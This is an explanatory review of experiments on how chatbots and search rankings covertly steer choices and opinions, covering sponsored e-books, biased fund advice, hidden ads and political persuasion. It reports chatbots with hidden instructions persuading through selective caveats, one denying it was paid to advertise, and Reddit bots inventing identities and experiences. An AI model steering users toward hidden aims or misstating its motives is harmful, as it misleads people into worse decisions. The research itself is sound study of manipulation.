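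The assistant can do this by choosing which facts to check. Suppose the shoe is narrow and made for normal arches. The 30 users it suits have normal arches and narrow feet, another 30 have normal arches and wide feet, and the remaining 40 have flat feet. An assistant that asks only about arches can truthfully tell 60 people that the shoe is made for arches like theirs, even though it is too narrow for 30 of them.

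The trick works because the provider loses no sales by discouraging people. The 40 people who get no recommendation become certain that the shoe is wrong for them, but they weren't going to buy it anyway. The provider sells less when users are more demanding. If the shoe suits a share p of users, and users buy only when the probability that it suits them is at least t, the provider can sell to a share p/t of them. Requiring a probability of 75% would therefore cut sales from 60 to 40.

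The result rests on strong assumptions, including that users know the rule behind the recommendations. Kamenica (2019) describes the model's decision makers as people who "understand how information is generated", which few chatbot users do. If users wrongly believe that the assistant recommends the shoe only to people it suits, the provider can recommend it to everyone and sell 100 pairs. Only 30 users then decide correctly, which leaves people worse off than if they had received no advice.

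The model also assumes that the provider is bound by its rule. Otherwise it could promise to be selective and then recommend the shoe to everyone. Users who expected this would ignore the recommendations, and sales would fall to zero. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can't make a binding commitment never gains more than one who can, so 60 sales is the maximum as long as users understand the situation. They mention that laws, contracts and reputation can bind a sender. A hidden system prompt does little to bind a provider, because an employee can edit it in minutes.

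Real conversations also have more than two possible outcomes. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli considers applying the model to persuasive AI and expects that listing all the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. The example therefore can't predict how many shoes a real chatbot would sell, but it does show that checking each statement for accuracy isn't enough to rule out steering.

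### The search engine manipulation effect

The best-known experiments on this kind of influence are about search engines and predate modern chatbots. *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) tested whether the order of search results could change how undecided people would vote. Participants read short biographies of two candidates, stated a preference, spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine called Kadoodle, and then stated their preference again.

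The American experiments used Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, candidates in Australia's 2010 election whom hardly any participant knew. All participants had access to the same 30 real web pages. One group saw the pages favouring Gillard first, another saw those favouring Abbott first, and a control group saw them in a neutral order. Some experiments masked the bias by moving one page that favoured the other candidate near the top. The final experiment was conducted in India during the 2014 national election, with voters who had not yet voted and knew the three candidates well.

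| Experiment | Participants | Increase in the favoured candidate's supporters | Showed no awareness of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 102 | 48.4% | 75% |
| San Diego, light mask | 102 | 63.3% | 85% |
| San Diego, stronger mask | 102 | 36.7% | 100% |
| All US states, stronger mask | 2,100 | 37.1% | 91.4% |
| India | 2,150 | 10.6% | 99.5% |

These percentages measure the increase in the favoured candidates' supporters, not the share of all voters who changed sides. In the national American experiment, the favoured candidates went from 701 supporters to 961 across two groups of 700 people. That is an increase of 37.1%, but the 260 additional supporters are only 18.6% of the 1,400 participants. In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig criticises the measure for adding up the effects of favouring each candidate, when a real manipulator would favour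 only one. She calculates that in India the biased rankings shifted between 2% and 4% of voters, depending on the candidate.

The original percentage does, however, give the change in the margin between two evenly matched candidates, because each voter who switches takes a vote from one and adds it to the other. In an example from the 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate, 80% of voters are online and 10% of those are undecided. If biased rankings raise the favoured candidate's support among these undecided voters by 25%, the margin moves by two percentage points.

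Epstein and Robertson's more dramatic figures have weaker support. The abstract's "20% or more" seems to come from India, where excluding people who had moved against the bias raised the increase from 10.6% to 19.8%. They reasoned that a search engine could avoid showing biased results to such people. The widely quoted 80% comes from one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the American sample. Zweig objects that anyone who tests enough small groups will find a striking result by chance. Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that the effect might fade within hours, and that their vague question about whether anything had "bothered" participants probably missed some who had noticed the bias.

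Later experiments have reproduced the basic effect, though many come from Epstein and his co-workers. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested 3,600 people in 39 countries and found an increase of 39.0%, which fell to 22.1% when participants saw a warning about the bias and to 13.8% when the warning was more detailed. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, found increases of 25.0% for opinions on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on the origins of homosexuality. They recruited the participants for the first two experiments in 2016 and admitted only people without strong views on the topic.

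In an independent test, *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) gave people with mild opinions ten search results on a debated topic, such as whether zoos should exist. Half of the results supported each side, and only the order varied. Most participants changed their attitude somewhat, but the order made no detectable difference. In the earlier experiments, nearly everything on the first page favoured one side, and most people read little beyond it. Draws and colleagues therefore suspect that people adopt the majority view among the pages they read, whatever the order. If they are right, chatbots deserve more concern than search rankings, because a chatbot selects what its users read.

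### Does the effect carry over to AI answers?

The answer-bot experiments by Epstein and colleagues tested 1,736 Americans on the same Australian election. A single spoken reply from a simulated Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, increased the favoured candidate's support by more than 40%, and several replies with the same bias increased it by more than 65%. However, adding a biased answer box to search results that were already biased made no significant difference. Some of the answers were blunt, such as a box that read "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", and participants knew almost nothing about Gillard.

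Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showing 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and others had none. The summaries moved attitudes in the expected direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to take an average person from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. Summaries that stressed harms also reduced people's intention to act and their support for related policies, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either.

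Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes, mainly for summaries about harms. People who trusted AI more were generally easier to influence. These are moderate effects from one short text on a page that still showed other results. A chatbot usually shows no competing results, though the experiment didn't measure how much difference that makes.

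### What limits a provider's influence?

Competition should help, since a user who gets bad advice from one chatbot can switch to another. Epstein and Li worry about web search because a single engine handles about 92% of it outside mainland China, so nobody can counter its bias the way a rival campaign answers an attack advertisement. Chatbot users can choose from several large providers, but they can only leave a biased service if they notice the bias, and a companion that remembers two years of conversations is hard to replace. Competition also does little if all the providers sell advertising and have the same incentive to bias their answers, or if several services rent the same model.

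In the shoe example, one independent review that mentioned the narrow fit would prevent the 30 unsuitable sales if buyers read it. But people probably check most often when a decision is expensive or an answer surprises them, and they have no reason to check a plausible answer to a minor question. They may also have learned not to check. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later study in Epstein's series, people come to trust the top search result because it is right about simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and then rely on it for open questions, such as which guitar to buy. The same could happen with a chatbot that is nearly always right about spelling and recipes. Even users who check may not get an independent second opinion, since Wikipedia was the most-cited site in all the search systems that Huang and colleagues compared directly.

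People with firm views are harder to influence. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), summarising earlier studies, reports that they rarely change their attitudes after a search, and that they engage less with opposing views. Firm views protect people on subjects they have already thought about, but those won't include most purchases or an unfamiliar medical treatment.

A provider that writes its intentions down risks a leak. Users have coaxed chatbots into revealing their system prompts, and an employee who objects to an instruction can pass it to a journalist. A leak is much less likely when only two or three people know, and if the slant comes from training rather than an instruction, there is no instruction to leak. Influence aimed at individuals is also hard to prove from outside. Epstein and Robertson argued that regulators would find biased rankings nearly impossible to detect, because a manipulator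 would show those rankings only to the most susceptible groups.

Concern for its reputation can restrain a provider that expects to be in business for years and has a lot to lose, depending on the odds of getting caught. Suppose a hidden preference for one sponsor earns $10 million, and exposure would cost $300 million in lost customers. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected loss is $30 million, which exceeds the gain. At 2%, the expected loss is $6 million and the scheme is profitable. Reputation is the weakest deterrent when the influence is slight and personalised, because exposure is unlikely, and when the owner plans to sell the company soon and be gone before customers leave.

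## Does hidden steering by a chatbot change what people choose?

Hidden steering means directing users towards an aim of the provider or a third party that the users don't know about. Secretly favouring a sponsor, for example, is profitable only if it changes what users do. Researchers have tested hidden steering on shopping, investing, personal problems and everyday advice, and in most of these experiments it changed people's choices considerably. It is less clear how much of the effect would persist outside an experiment.

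### Secretly sponsored books

The e-book study by Salvi and colleagues is the best test of whether a chatbot's words matter more than where it puts a product. In two experiments in January and February 2026, the researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced from $3 to $10. They registered their predictions and methods beforehand.

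Most participants described what they wanted to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2) and three American (Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2). Each time the model searched the catalogue, it got five books, one of which the software had randomly marked as sponsored. Sponsored books therefore suited people no better than the others, and someone choosing on merit would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

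One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Another used a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the other three groups, the chatbot had hidden instructions to persuade people to take the sponsored book. One of these groups got no warning. Another was warned in advance and saw a "Sponsored" label beside the promoted books. In the last group, the chatbot also had instructions to be subtle enough that nobody would notice.

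Participants could then keep their book or swap it for $1. They also said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Finally, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people again choose between the book and the cash.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books | Change in share keeping the book after the reveal |
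|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| The same, told to be subtle | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

(The score is the share of a person's guesses that were right, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.)

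Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 percentage points with the same layout. All five models had similar effects.

The models persuaded mostly by treating the books unequally. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about other books, and they were much more likely to connect it to the reader's tastes. They attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. They rarely made outright false claims. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book after conversations with more caveats and flatter descriptions of the other books, more so than after conversations with more praise. The researchers didn't vary these tactics, so this is a correlation, but it fits the earlier point that a provider can steer people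 without lying.

With the label and warning, the rate fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Judging by the margins of error, the true effect could be anything from no reduction to a reduction of about 12 percentage points. The labelled group also took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one. A label may help somewhat, but it did not come close to undoing the persuasion. Some models presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

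Telling the chatbot to be subtle made its persuasion less effective for the sponsor. Compared with the chatbot that only placed the sponsored book first, ordinary persuasion led 34 more shoppers per 100 to choose a sponsored book and about 13 more per 100 to report bias. Subtle persuasion led to 14 more sponsored choices and about 5 more reports per 100. (The starting rate of reports, about 10 per 100, is an estimate from the paper's other figures.) The number of bias reports per additional sponsored choice was nearly the same in both cases, so the instruction seems to have weakened the persuasion more than it disguised it.

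Most people noticed no bias under either kind of persuasion. Only 22.3% of those who faced ordinary persuasion reported any bias, but when they named the promoted books, they were right 80% of the time.

Between 30% and 39% of participants kept their book instead of taking the dollar, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction. Another explanation is that the choices were easy to change because most participants barely wanted the books. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet about two thirds of people preferred $1 to their book. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

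### When the recommended option is worse

The book experiment left open whether steering harms people. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a choice with a right answer. Participants set up a savings plan and chose between two funds that followed the same invented stock index but charged different fees. The final value of an investment was

(x − β)(1 − α) × market growth

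where x is the regular payment, β the fee on each purchase and α the share the fund takes at the end.

Suppose, using invented fees, that fund A charges $1 per purchase and takes 4% at the end, while fund B charges $4 and takes 0.5%. Before any market gains or losses, someone who invests $100 a month keeps $95.04 of each payment with A and $95.52 with B, so B is better whatever the market does. For someone who invests $50 a month, A is better, with $47.04 against $45.77. The right answer is certain but takes some arithmetic to find, as with many real financial products.

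A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini promoted one of the funds, chosen at random. Compared with no advice, the share of people who chose correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better fund and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. Telling another group that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no measurable difference.

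Greubel and colleagues also paid ordinary participants a commission to act as advisers. These advisers steered people too, but when both they and the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund, the chatbot reduced correct choices by 13.6 points more. Professional financial advisers had a larger effect than the ordinary participants, but still a smaller one than the chatbot.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* that harmful steering also works on personal problems. They gave 233 people hypothetical problems with four possible solutions each. In the financial problems, such as buying a fitness tracker, one product fitted the stated needs and budget. The others were a suspiciously cheap item that might not exist, an overpriced one, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. In the emotional problems, such as a quarrel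 with a close friend, the best option was to deal with the problem actively, and the others were to avoid it, vent or blame oneself.

Participants rated the options, talked to a GPT-4o chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of the chatbot tried to help. Another had a hidden aim of promoting a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

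| Change after the conversation | Helpful chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The effect on harmful switches is between medium and large by the usual convention (a Cohen's h of about 0.68 in both areas). The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for harmful financial switches with the helpful chatbot, but 28.3% fits the reported effect size. Even 28.3% is high for a chatbot meant to help, which suggests that the problems were hard or its advice was sometimes poor.

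Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough for a chatbot to steer people's choices, and that expertise in manipulation adds little. Giving the chatbot a list of manipulation tactics added almost nothing to the rate of harmful switches. However, the chatbot without the list still had a description of the participant's personality and an instruction to consider the weaknesses associated with it. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can manipulate people without a list of tactics, but it doesn't test whether a bare instruction such as "sell this product" would be enough.

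More than three quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative chatbot described it as helpful. On the financial problems, 13% of people who used the simpler version and 29% of those who used the version with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked. On the emotional problems, fewer than 10% did in either group.

### Advertisements inside the answers

Advertisements placed in ordinary answers are a milder kind of steering. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests and promoted a suitable product in its replies. One participant asked for help with a cover letter for a teaching job and got a draft that mentioned using the design platform Canva. The 179 participants did everyday tasks with a chatbot that had no advertisements, unlabelled ones or labelled ones, and the researchers didn't tell them the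 study was about advertising.

Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with advertisements noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. Some thought the links were references and trusted the answers more because of them. About half of those who got a "Sponsored" label didn't notice it, and only four people clicked on it. Far more people asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to remove them. One person asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no.

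Participants gave GPT-4o the highest ratings for credibility, helpfulness and relevance when it included unlabelled advertisements, and lower ratings when the advertisements were labelled or absent. Each group had only about 30 people, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but there is little sign that people disliked advertisements they hadn't recognised. Once they read about the practice in the questionnaire, many called it manipulative or intrusive.

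In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) write that advertisements in a chatbot's replies influenced people's choices about products in a study they helped conduct. The study recorded people's opinions and what they said about their own behaviour, but not purchases, so it is stronger evidence about whether people notice such advertisements than about whether the advertisements change what they choose. The chatbot also advertised at every opportunity, which a real provider might avoid. OpenAI has said that advertisements will not alter ChatGPT's replies, so the study tested a possible design rather than ChatGPT's current one.

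### Spending more without a hidden instruction

Chatbots can raise spending even when nobody has told them to. In the shopping experiment that ProMarket described, 265 people got €15 to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon and could keep what they didn't spend. *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) reports that people who used ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than those who used standard search. A version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards expensive products had the largest effect, raising spending by more than €1 on average, or about 7% of the budget.

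The more expensive clothes did not have higher user ratings. Star ratings measure quality only roughly, since a shirt with the same rating could last longer, but the shoppers had no clear evidence that they were getting more for their money. They also found the task harder than participants who used search did, and they trusted the chatbots less than those participants trusted search, so trust doesn't explain the extra spending.

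Zac and Gal offer two explanations for the higher spending. Amazon's search tends to show best sellers, while the chatbots favoured well-known brands, which often cost more. The chatbot with steering instructions also used slightly warmer language, and in one conversation it presented a more expensive black T-shirt as an investment that would last longer. The experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Since the unmodified chatbots also raised spending, an auditor who compares a suspect chatbot with a standard one could miss part of the effect.

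### Can beliefs be steered and predicted?

A chatbot can also change what people believe without selling them anything. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. They then talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again.

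In four of the six groups, the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as selling something) or meant to benefit the user. In two of these four groups, it also had the participant's personal profile. In the remaining two groups, the chatbot had no hidden aim, and it had the profile in only one of them.

Beliefs moved by nearly 16 points on average, up or down. This figure includes the groups without a hidden aim, so it measures the general effect of talking to a chatbot, plus any random change in people's ratings. A harmful aim doubled the odds of a shift in the harmful direction (an odds ratio of 2.01), which is a better measure of steering. If 30% of people would otherwise have moved that way, the share would rise to about 46%. Some of the "harmful" beliefs are debatable, such as the belief that AI can provide emotional support. The researchers also didn't check whether the changes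 lasted.

A provider that could predict who would change their mind could target those people. Shen and colleagues therefore gave four language models each person's first rating and the full conversation, and asked them to predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, where 1 would be perfect. GPT-4o did best, but its predictions were still off by 14.3 points on average. Predicting that nobody would change would have been off by about 15.7 points, and Llama 3.1 did worse than that. Adding each person's age, personality and values barely helped most of the models.

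These predictions used conversations that had already happened, so they provide little evidence about whether susceptible people can be identified in advance, but they are relevant to auditing. The researchers also tested existing tools for detecting manipulation in text. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with how far beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). An auditor who counts manipulative phrases may flag conversations that changed nobody's mind and miss others that did.

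### From experiments to real purchases

The experiments are better at separating the effects of persuasion and placement than at predicting real sales. In the book experiment, with the same layout, people chose sponsored books 26.8% of the time when the descriptions were neutral and 61.2% of the time when they were persuasive. In the fund and fitness-tracker experiments, people saw all the options in advance, so the chatbot couldn't influence them by hiding any. The clothing experiment mixed persuasion and placement.

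Evidence from ordinary chatbot use suggests smaller effects. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) studied web browsing and conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that users had agreed to share. When a chatbot recommended a brand in which the user had shown no recent interest, they compared the user's browsing over the following week with earlier weeks.

| Within a week of a recommendation | Usual rate | After the recommendation |
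|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Visited the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Visited a shop's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% |

A passing mention of a brand had less than half the effect of a recommendation, which again suggests that wording matters. Similar brands that the same answer left out gained very little. However, users may have been leaning towards the recommended brand already, and the data don't include purchases. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Nothing indicates that these recommendations were secretly steered, so the results show how much a normal recommendation can do. More than nine in ten people didn't search for the brand, whereas everyone in the book experiment had to choose a book.

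People can also check a recommendation before they buy. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT, LLM referrals convert worse than Google Search* reports that, across 973 online shops, visitors from ChatGPT bought less often than visitors from Google. Users often verify the chatbot's suggestions on other sites first, according to one of the researchers, quoted in Mobile Marketing Reads' *ChatGPT boosts e-commerce traffic but lags in sales conversion, study finds*. Later Adobe figures, reported in Miami Herald's *AI-referred US shoppers browse longer, spend more per visit, data shows*, point the other way, with AI referrals bringing in 53% more revenue per visit than other sources. Neither result measures persuasion, because people who click through from a chatbot may differ from other shoppers. But checking is an important defence, and Salvi and colleagues asked their participants not to look the books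 up online.

Small stakes probably exaggerate the effect too. Someone paid $2 for an 11-minute task has little reason to question a decent suggestion, and would presumably take more care when buying a car. But care helps less when the options are hard to compare, as with the two funds, and many expensive decisions involve comparisons like that.

The experiments could also underestimate what a real provider could do for other reasons. Each person used the chatbot for a single session, while a commercial chatbot may have months of stored conversations with a user and a record of good advice. Salvi and colleagues picked sponsored books at random, but a real advertiser would pay to reach the readers most likely to want its book. But repeated use could work against the provider, because a customer who regrets several purchases may start to suspect the chatbot.

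The researchers' chatbots also had no reputation to lose. The reveal in the book experiment is only weak evidence of how much exposure would hurt a real company, because people could give up the book but had no ongoing relationship with the chatbot to end.

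## How far can a chatbot move political opinions?

In experiments, one conversation with a chatbot that argues for a position moves people's opinions by roughly 2 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, and most of the change fades within months. An eight-week field experiment in 2026 suggests that hidden persuasion during everyday chatbot use has a much smaller effect. Political opinions are hard to move by any method. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives less than one percentage point as a realistic estimate of how much political advertising shifts vote choices.

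### Experiments with voters

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns, in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. Two months before the 2024 American election, 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that promoted one candidate, chosen at random. The researchers had told the chatbot to be respectful, rely on facts and adapt its arguments to the person's stated preferences. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

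The effects were largest among people who initially opposed the promoted candidate. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives these figures for them:

| Experiment | Participants | Opponents' movement towards the candidate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, chatbot for Harris | 2,306 in both US groups | 3.9 points |
| United States, chatbot for Trump | | 1.5 points |
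| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 points |

About one person in 25 in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland reported changing how they intended to vote, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. The effect was probably smaller in the United States because most people there had already made up their minds about Trump and Harris. When the researchers ran a similar experiment in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, opinions moved by ten points or more.

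Conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about personality, and a chatbot became much less persuasive when the researchers barred it from using facts. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but those promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in the models' knowledge.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

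*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), the largest study so far, tried to separate the possible causes. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for up to ten turns with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

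| What the researchers compared | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training, with the same post-training | +1.8 points |
| Two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training by OpenAI | +3.5 points |
| Open models with and without a system that picks the most persuasive reply | +2.3 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, against "Be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 points |
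| With and without information about the user | +0.4 points |

To isolate the effect of model size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of very different sizes the same post-training on ordinary conversations. Among these models, the larger ones were more persuasive. Among commercial models, which each company trains in its own way, size made no reliable difference. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

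The system that picked replies was a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and the second model chose one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the effect of an older version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large provider's cooperation. Training the open models to imitate successful past conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

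The researchers also tried eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, which relies on asking people about their experiences and listening.

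Personalisation had a surprisingly small effect, given how much of the concern about AI manipulation centres on it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, the chatbots in the British experiments were given only a person's opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine details such as age and party. Neither study tested a chatbot with months of stored conversations.

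The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions. The researchers randomised the models and instructions but not the number of claims, so the link is weaker evidence of causation than the comparisons in the table.

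Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later tested the explanation more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, who could earn cash prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters (including four world champions), 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. The debaters' messages were about 54 words long and took a minute and a half to write, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly.

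When the researchers limited the AI's replies to roughly the length and speed of the debaters', its claims fell from 37 per conversation to 12. It was then no more persuasive than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. Because the limit changed speed, length and the number of claims together, this test can't separate their effects. In a separate analysis, however, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

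The AI also outperformed professional canvassers at raising money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for the canvassers.

### Why were the more persuasive settings less accurate?

Across the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, the share of accurate claims fell to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at first. Nearly 30% of the claims under those settings were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

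David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one in *Nature*, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts to invent them. On this view, the falsehoods are a by-product and don't make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers tested this by telling one model to use fabricated information, which made it no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit from lying.

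Persuaders also seem to lose little by making inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners therefore provide little check on accuracy, which depends mostly on whoever trains and instructs the model.

### Bias without an argument

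A chatbot can also favour one side while appearing only to help. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one answer. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, they were twice as likely as people without the assistant to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and their own opinions moved the same way.

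Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Science Advances* in March 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes them in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools while an assistant suggested phrases in favour of the tests. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than those of people who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the information can't fully explain the shift.

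*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how a chatbot might shift political opinions. People in the study accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions had already determined which ideas they would consider. For example, a man writing about school tests might sincerely agree with a suggestion that they help poor children get noticed, and never consider the objection he would have thought of by himself.

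Partisan bias has a similar effect in conversation. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans each played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They discussed their plan with a chatbot that was neutral or had an undisclosed liberal or conservative bias. Democrats who got the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Nearly half of all participants in this task asked the chatbot for its opinion.

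Chatbots can also shift opinions through biases that nobody deliberately gave them. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* reports that when chatbots answered simple questions with summaries of historical events, the summaries shifted readers' opinions because of leanings the models had picked up in training.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers posted more than 1,500 comments from 34 accounts without revealing that AI had written them.

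For each post, the system generated 16 possible replies, another model chose the best, and the account posted it after a random delay. In one version of the experiment, a model first inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Another used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. Some of the accounts claimed professional expertise or personal trauma.

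*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the experiment as halted after a backlash, but by its own timeline the experiment had already finished. The experimenters informed the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators made the experiment public on 26 April. Users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, that the accounts had profiled them and that the forum banned undisclosed AI. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The experimenters' draft paper was withdrawn from circulation, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

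After the moderators released the comments, Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the AI's tactics in June 2026. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or background. In 65%, it appealed to personal experience it could not have had. Three quarters cited outside sources such as studies or laws, and 93% disagreed with or corrected the user, usually with some concession. Many also relied on mental shortcuts, such as using a vivid case to suggest that something is common (44%).

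Some of these figures are less alarming than they look. Jaidka and Ahmed counted 46% of comments as targeting the user's identity, but their published examples include one that merely mentioned teenagers and another that mentioned American tourists. The comparison with human commenters comes from earlier studies, not from the same discussions. They also described the AI's tactics without testing which ones won deltas.

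### How long do the effects last, and who moves most?

About a third of the effect remained after a month in Lin and colleagues' American experiment, and between 36% and 42% in the British one. The longest follow-up, in the comparison with debaters and canvassers, took place after five to ten months. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The increase in donations had also disappeared after four and a half months, when the researchers offered people a new £1. A campaign that used a chatbot in the last week before an election would lose much less of the effect by election day than one that used it in the spring.

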